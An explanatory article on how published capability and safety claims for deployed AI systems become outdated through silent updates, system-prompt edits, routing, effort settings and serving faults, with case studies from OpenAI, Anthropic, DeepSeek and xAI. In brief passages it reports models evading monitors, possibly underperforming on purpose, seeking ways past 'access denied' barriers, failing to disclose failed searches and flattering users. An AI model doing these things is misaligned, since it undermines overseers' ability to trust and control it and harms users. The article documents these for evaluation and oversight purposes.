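# Outdated capability claims and the re-evaluation of deployed AI systems

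## What capability claims say and which parts of a deployed system can change

A capability claim is a published statement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, cannot do, or does at a stated rate. Test scores for safety behaviour, such as how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, count too. AI developers publish most of these claims when they launch a system. They then keep changing the system by training new versions, rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to new tools and adjusting the filters around it. A claim made at launch can therefore stop being accurate for the system people use.

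The company that develops and serves a model is its provider. A company that builds a product on the model, such as a bank that uses it in a customer chat, is a deployer. Deployers also make their own changes to the system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that regulators, deployers and researchers increasingly treat published test results as evidence of how a system behaves. This makes sense only if the system that was tested is the one they are dealing with.

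### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record called a model card. Researchers had been finding serious errors in face recognition and other commercial systems only after companies put them into use. The card has nine headings, including intended use, test results broken down by groups of people, and caveats. Under the first heading, the developer gives the model's date and version so readers can check whether they have the latest model and match known bugs to the right one. The paper's two examples were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments, which are simple enough that a version number identifies most of what matters about them.

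Model cards became too limited for large language models. Anthropic lists its document for Claude 3 as a "Model Card" and the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a "System Card". In a system card, a developer reports a whole system's tests, limits and safeguards, usually at launch. System cards are also far longer than model cards. The one for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

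OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, for example, reports tests of several different set-ups, so a reader has to check which one a given number belongs to. The card first rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to them. It then gives test results for refusals, health advice, factual errors, deception and many other areas. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get past the model's refusals, without the safeguards that surround the model in production. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that group switched on.

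The card also has a change log, with six entries between September 9 and September 29. OpenAI publishes separate documents for some later changes, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 7 card for an update to two models that kept their names. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists such updates and addenda beside the cards for new models. Testing and reporting still happen mainly at launch. On a web page it opened for continuing results, OpenAI wrote that "system cards describe safety metrics at launch", a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

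OpenAI warns that the comparison values a new card gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values at launch. Two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, may come from different versions of the model, different versions of the test or ordinary variation between runs.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims that a system *can* do something are the easiest to check, because anyone with access can try. One example is OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, under which Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, provided it has "the right tools and access". When such a claim becomes outdated, customers tend to find out soon because something they paid for stops working, and whoever planned around the ability bears the consequences.

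Outdated *cannot-do* claims are harder to notice. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Four months later, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. A finding like the one on Sol is based on failed attempts with particular tools, prompts and amounts of computation. With better tools the system may succeed, but few users will report it, because few people keep trying what the documentation rules out. Regulators and deployers may meanwhile omit precautions that they now need. Less seriously, people may avoid using a system for work that it can now do well.

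A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this undetected. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, raises the same worry about GPT-6.2's biology tests, though more on general grounds than because of the scores.

*Rate* claims look the most exact but depend the most on the test. In simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, OpenAI measured how often a model caused an outcome such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak. Astra's rate was 3.4%. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks adversarial, so the figure does not predict how often such outcomes will occur in an ordinary office. A single failure cannot show that a rate claim is outdated. A deployer who planned human review around a 3% failure rate would expect occasional failures, and would have to count many cases before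 noticing that the rate had risen to 8%.

The fourth kind of claim is an argument that a system is *safe enough because it cannot* do something. For example, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request as risky biology, the request goes to another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so cannot give a malicious user as much help. If someone finds a way to get more biological capability out of Opus 5, the protection will weaken even though the classifier still works as designed.

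In June 2026 the news site Silicon Canals reported that flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8. By August they went to Opus 5, so Anthropic had to make its claim of inability again for a newer model, even though the product was still called Fable 5. OpenAI reasoned similarly for GPT-5.6, fitting the safeguards to each model's capability profile. A stale claim of this kind probably does the most harm, because it is a developer's reason for leaving out a stronger safeguard.

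### The layers of a deployed system

Several parts of a deployed system together produce what a user sees. The full combination of parts is the configuration, and the model's public name identifies only a small part of it.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the model's public name change? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Provider; a deployer can choose another one | Yes with a fixed identifier, no with an alias |
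| Serving software and numerical precision | Whoever hosts the model: the provider or a hosting company | No |
| System prompt | Provider in its own apps, deployer in its products | No |
| Reasoning effort | Provider sets the options, deployer or user picks one | No |
| Retrieval | Whoever runs the search and the document store | No |
| Tools | Provider for built-in tools, deployer for its own | Rarely |
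| Scaffold | Whoever builds the app or agent | No, though the product may get its own name |
| Filters | Provider, hosting company or deployer | Rarely |
| Routing | Provider; partly the deployer | No |

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes an alias for the "Instant" model in ChatGPT, whose snapshot OpenAI updates regularly. The list of available versions contains only the alias, so developers can't choose a fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5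 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot.

Serving software runs the snapshot on the host's computers and uses the model's probabilities to pick each next word. Numerical precision is the number of bits the host uses for each of the model's internal values. Lower precision costs less to run but can alter the output. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI hosted the open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq hosted it at undisclosed precision. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) behind a model identifier, but says that updates to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

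The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a provider or deployer places before every conversation. Its effect can be large, but it varies by model. OpenAI ran the workplace tests twice, the second time with instructions on when the model must stop and ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. For the deception tests, OpenAI left out the anti-deception instructions that it includes in all its own products. Those results are therefore more relevant to deployers who use the model without such instructions than to ChatGPT.

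Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. OpenAI's *Models* page lists five levels for Astra, from low to max, under one identifier. Several of the headline results in Astra's card are for maximum effort. One test presents the model with a barrier it should respect, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum effort, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A deployer who selects low effort to save money needs results measured at that setting.

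Retrieval is a search step that fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The store of documents changes whenever somebody adds or deletes a file, which affects whether claims about factual accuracy still hold. How the model responds when search fails also matters. OpenAI gave models tasks that call for a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra.

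Tools are functions that the model can call, such as web search, code execution or access to a customer database. In 2026, Google changed the built-in tools for its Antigravity agent. The earlier version had no tool for searching files and code, so the agent used shell commands instead; the newer version has two search tools. Google marked the change with a version name and scheduled the old version, antigravity-preview-05-2026, for shutdown on October 5. A deployer who connects a model to its own payment system may change what the model can do far more than Google's update did, but that change will not appear in any public version name.

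The scaffold is the software that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model's public name had not changed since September 3, but the model now worked inside a scaffold that keeps it running without a user present.

Filters block or divert requests and answers. Abraham and Bucknall document that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and that OpenAI's own developer interface does not have this filter. Occasionally a model gets a separate name because of its filters. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and that Fable 5 differs in its layer of classifiers. But Anthropic kept the name Fable 5 when it updated the biology classifier on August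 6, 2026.

Routing determines which model answers a request. Anthropic switches flagged Fable requests to an Opus model by default in its own apps and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it. Developers who use its API have to configure the switch themselves, so two products can handle the same question differently. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample tells developers in its responses which route a request took.

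### Stale claims and silent updates

A claim is stale if the evidence supported it when the developer published it but no longer supports it for the system now in use. This excludes claims that were wrong from the start, such as Astra's original scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, which OpenAI revised on September 22 because it had misconfigured the run.

An outdated claim can overstate or understate a system's current performance, and a single change can cause both errors. If a provider tightens the biology filter on a model, the published biology score will overstate the help users get, and the published refusal rate for dangerous biology requests will be too low. The gap between a model's ability and the help users get can be large. So many biology requests to Fable 5 fall back to weaker models that Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research, regardless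 of what the underlying model can do.

A claim can also lapse without being false. If a provider points an alias at a new snapshot, the old snapshot's score may still be exactly right for the new one, but nobody knows until someone tests the new configuration. Such a lapse causes no failure that would draw attention to it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether one has occurred, because none of the nine providers lets them match the model it serves to a published evaluation.

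Some of these changes are what Abraham and Bucknall call silent updates, which materially affect what users experience but which the provider does not disclose with a named version and an effective date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier or to routing qualifies even if the model's weights stay the same. The October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna does not qualify, because OpenAI published a separate, dated card for it. Both silent and announced updates can leave existing claims true or make them false, but after an announcement people at least know that they should ask for new results.

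## When the model changes under the same name

A provider can train a new version of a model and serve it under the old name. The scores in the launch card then belong to a version that people no longer use. In its card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI (2026) therefore limited the scores to "the version shipped on 2/26/2026". To learn how much scores change after that, someone has to run the same test on every version. OpenAI published a series of such results in August 2026, in its card for an update to GPT-5.6.

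### Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant

The series covers GPT-5.5 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on May 5, 2026 and updated it on May 28 and June 24 without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the May update as an improvement to "response style and quality". For June, *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), from the app-change tracker Tech Dev Notes, lists better recognition of users' goals, closer adherence to complex instructions and better local shopping results. The model's scores for handling sexual content and gore both changed considerably, which few people would expect from such updates.

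| Test (higher is better) | Launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

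The metric, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of the model's answers that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid, so 1 is a perfect score. In the simulated conversations, an artificial user reacts to the model's replies over a long exchange, and OpenAI scores every message from the model, not just the last.

The failure rate (1 minus the score) for disallowed sexual content fell from 16.4% at launch to 1.1% in May, then rose to 3.0% in June. A deployer who still relied on the launch figure in July would have overestimated the failure rate on this test more than fivefold, while one who relied on the May figure would have underestimated it by almost two-thirds.

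These rates are useful mainly for comparing versions on the same hard cases, not for estimating how often ChatGPT users saw such content. OpenAI built the test from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and ran it without the filters that ChatGPT uses alongside the model. So a gore score of 0.604 doesn't mean that four in ten ChatGPT conversations about violence went wrong.

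Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Hate scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 match zero, one and two failures in 57 conversations. If the test is about that size, the June version's drop on hate reflects a difference of only two conversations. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version and found statistically significant declines of about six points each on gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm. Scores on the same three tests had risen by 22, 13 and 13 points between launch and June, so those larger changes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

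The launch card is a poor baseline for comparing versions of a model, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test data also change. In that card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant 0.703 on gore and 0.827 on hate. In August it gave the same version 0.604 and 1.000. The August figures show the hate score falling from 1.000 for the launch version to 0.965 for the June version, but comparing the June version's score with the launch card would suggest a rise from 0.827.

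The August card also reports tests run at two levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product, because most people use the model that way. It ran the capability tests at maximum effort to find the upper limit of what the model can do. The same update gave paying subscribers a slider for effort, and if they turn it up, the safety scores may no longer apply to the model as they use it.

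On August 6, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July version of Sol. "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore referred to two models at once, which OpenAI distinguishes by month in the card.

The July and August versions had similar measured capabilities. In a biology test where the model must pick out the one protein that binds to a target, the July version succeeded in 7.6% of tasks and the August version in 5.3%, both far below OpenAI's 30% warning level. OpenAI skipped the AI self-improvement tests for the August version because it had performed much like the July version on several other tests. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions of the August models. Some of the card's conclusions about the August version therefore depend on its similarity to other versions.

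The lower score on simulated self-harm also shows how hard such changes can be to interpret. When OpenAI tried the new Sol on live users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the mismatch. The difficult test may exaggerate a small decline, or the live experiment may have been too coarse to detect a rare failure.

### Problems that the launch tests did not cover

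An update can also reveal a weakness that nobody had measured at launch. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, introduced two tests, one using conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and one covering unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

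OpenAI also ran both tests on the August 15 version, which scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.926 and 0.976 for the October version. For seven weeks, millions of people had used a model that failed almost three-quarters of these mental health cases, and the launch card included no score that would have shown this.

The jump probably exaggerates the change in ordinary use. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. Failures on the mental health test fell by 90%, but OpenAI estimates that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of its desired behaviour in ordinary use.

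The same update made some other scores slightly worse. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52. With that many questions, the three-point rise is probably real, though small. A deployer using the model to look up facts would have had little reason to expect these changes from an update about emotional distress.

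In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. On Sunday it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

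The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

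Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model harms people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial, just as they do when they click thumbs-up. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

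The only warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided the good test results outweighed these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It had research projects on emotional reliance but had not yet made them part of the launch process. After the rollback, it began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

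OpenAI's April 2025 update conflicted with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. A general statement like this can stop being true of the deployed model without any test result showing it. No published score became false, because OpenAI had no sycophancy score to publish. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

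### Worse answers from an unchanged model

Users can get worse answers even when the provider has not retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the software and hardware that served its Claude models that August and September.

The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some of them were affected much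 more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of chip, Google's TPUs. The error occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was harder to find. Anthropic's serving software picks each next word at random from the most likely candidates, and it used an approximate method to find those candidates faster. Under some conditions, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely word. A workaround from December 2024 hid this error until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and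 fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5, saw reports consistent with it for Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. It had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

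The launch scores for Sonnet 4 could remain accurate for the model throughout, but they were less accurate for what some customers received. The effect depended on where a customer had bought access. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A Vertex AI customer and a heavy Claude Code user could therefore have reached different but correct conclusions about the quality of Sonnet 4 that August.

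### Capability scores that no longer match the name

During the faults at Anthropic, an old score could overstate how well the model worked for customers. When an update makes a model more capable, an old score understates it. DeepSeek, for example, repeatedly changed the model behind the alias deepseek-chat, and its *Change Log* (2026) gives before-and-after scores for several of these changes.

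| Update of deepseek-chat | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | 63.9 | 77.6 |
| June 2024 | MATH (competition problems) | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| December 10, 2024 | MATH-500 (a selection of such problems) | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| March 2025 | AIME (a hard school mathematics contest) | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| March 2025 | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 59.1 | 68.4 |

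Suppose a developer had tried deepseek-chat for a mathematics tutor in early March 2025 and found it too weak. By the end of the month, the same code with the same model name would have called a model that solved 50% more contest problems. The developer would have needed to read the change log or repeat the trial to find out.

Some intervals between changes were short. DeepSeek replaced the version of December 10, 2024 with an entirely new model, V3, sixteen days later. In September 2025 it changed the model behind the alias twice within a week. An outside tester whose trial lasted several weeks could easily have combined results from two models.

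The entries for deepseek-chat describe gains in mathematics, coding and writing but contain no scores for refusing dangerous requests, so a reader cannot tell from them whether an older safety result still held. DeepSeek isn't unusual. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine providers in their sample explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the model name deepseek-chat at its new V4-Flash model and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. On September 10 it began sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. On October 17 it upgraded the model behind deepseek-flash, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3 in five weeks. Some of that gain may come from the test set-up, because DeepSeek ran the October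 test with Claude Code as the scaffold and names no scaffold for the September score.

The published score for OpenAI's o3 did not match the released model from the day of its release. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests AI systems on puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a new o3 system scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

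OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had tuned the released model for chat and products and added the ability to process images. It had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 data, the source of the puzzles, but did not train the released model on that data directly. It also offered customers less computation than the preview had used. Because all of this changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed to the drop.

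At its highest effort setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using the figure because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier. The December scores were correct for the model that ARC Prize tested, but a poor guide to the one customers could use.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

When a score falls after an update, the model may have lost an ability, or it may still have it but respond differently to the test's prompts. The best-known dispute over this distinction concerns GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including judging whether a given number was prime.

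In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, all of which were, and reported that its accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but a model could have scored 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, made this objection and also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and the update had only changed which way the model guessed.

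Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its accuracy was about the same as if it had given one answer every time.

The 84% for March may not reflect a real ability, because a simple shortcut would earn almost the same score. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2 or 5, which anyone can see from the last digit. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would get about 84% on the mixed set.

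| Way of answering | 500 primes only | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Looking only at the last digit | 100% | about 84% |

This does not prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut, but it explains how the two teams could get such different results for the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out numbers with small factors, so the last digit was no help.

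The teams also interpreted the model's written reasoning differently. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March version's answers and found the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an answer in which the model listed every prime it needed to check, up to 139, and then stated that none divided the number, without showing any of the divisions.

Between March and June, GPT-4 indisputably stopped following the instruction to think step by step, which Chen and colleagues had given the models. In March, the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it made almost no difference because GPT-4 gave only the answer. The average length of its responses fell from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result.

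The paper's coding test has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had dropped from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. Chen and colleagues did not remove the marks to check whether the code inside was correct, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4's ability to program.

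Products that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program still broke, however. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that changed behaviour and lost ability can affect users similarly, since prompts that took a long time to develop may suddenly stop working. The June update made claims about how often the model produces usable code outdated, because those claims are about behaviour. A claim that the model *cannot* do something is about ability, and a low score under one prompt is weak evidence for it. The scores for GPT-5.5 Instant also measure behaviour, namely how often the model produced forbidden content on the test's prompts. They don't establish what someone could get it to produce with other prompts.

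Narayanan and Kapoor expected a model's abilities to stay largely the same between updates. They argued that models acquire abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper training afterwards mostly changes behaviour. That expectation is less safe now. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash by repeating only the later training, keeping the same architecture and size, and reported agent scores far above those of the preview version of V4-Pro, another model in the family. DeepSeek may have taught the model new skills or brought out skills it already had. Either way, a developer who had ruled out a task because the earlier V4-Flash failed at it would have had to test again.

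## When the system prompt, settings or tools change

A system can also change while the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to the software around the model.

| Change in Claude Code | Type of change | Active in 2026 | Models affected |
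|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | Setting | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | Scaffold | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | System prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Developers who called the same models through Anthropic's API had none of these problems, so a benchmark run through the API would not have detected them. The changes affected different users at different times, and the first complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic's own tests at first did not reproduce the problems.

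### Edits to the system prompt

An edit to the system prompt can reach all users within hours, without any training. In the Claude Code edit, Anthropic added two sentences instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. It did so because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy.

Anthropic tested the wording for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. When it investigated the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests and removed individual lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic deleted the instruction. The comparison is useful because only the prompt differed, but Anthropic does not name the test or give a margin of error. The worst result from a large set of tests can also exaggerate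 an effect, although a similar drop on two models is less likely to be chance. Anyone who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days was judging the model and this instruction together.

Leaving out the system prompt has a much larger effect on some safety scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how the company's models responded to clearly harmful requests in seven languages. Anthropic sent the requests through the API without a system prompt, and also tested the models on claude.ai, its chat website, with that site's system prompt. The table gives the share of requests for which the model provided some harmful help.

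| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the four models without a system prompt, but with one it almost tied for best, and Opus 5 failed three times as often as Fable 5.1. A deployer choosing between these two models cannot tell from the table which will be safer in a product with its own system prompt.

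Anthropic grades this test strictly. In many of Fable 5.1's failures, the model refused a request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. With the claude.ai prompt, it did this much less often but refused slightly more harmless requests (0.34% instead of none). Anthropic used a "near-final" version of the prompt for Fable 5.1, so even the claude.ai figures may not exactly match what users got on launch day.

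Prompt edits caused several public failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer blamed a new employee and said the company had removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

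A second edit, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, led Grok to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorized change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Neowin noted that xAI did not disclose who had made it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

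These measures did not prevent a worse failure two months later, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*, an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had restored a set of old instructions. They affected how Grok interpreted users' posts on X and made it prone to echo extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then temporarily disabled the bot, deleted the old code and published a new system prompt. In its apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

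xAI had also edited the visible system prompt that Monday. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI capabilities, told Fortune (2025) that the new version told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views if it could substantiate them. Hansen linked this edit to the rightward shift in Grok's answers. Both changes may have contributed, and outsiders had no way to separate them. If xAI's account is right, reading the published prompt would not have been enough to predict the failure, because other code was adding instructions of its own. Any test results for the underlying model would have remained accurate throughout those 16 hours, but they would have been of no use for judging the bot.

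### Reasoning effort and other settings

Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code to prevent long waits during which the program seemed to freeze. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and later added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. For almost five weeks, scores measured at high effort therefore overstated the performance most users got, although those users could have restored the old setting.

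The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels in September. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, the model scored 58 at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, where it produced eleven times as much text. The model made most of that gain by the second-highest level, where it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at maximum effort. The older Fable 5 scored 62 at maximum effort, so a deployer who switched from that setup to Fable 5.1 at low effort to save money could end up with a weaker system.

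The effect can be larger on long professional tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's score on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, varied by 407 Elo points across effort levels. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size predicts that the model at its best setting would win about 91% of comparisons with itself at its worst.

More effort doesn't always help. Vending-Bench is a simulation in which the model runs a vending machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally listed maximum effort as the setting at which the model did best on this test, but the change log corrects this to high effort. A deployer who had copied the original setting would have paid for more computation and got a worse result.

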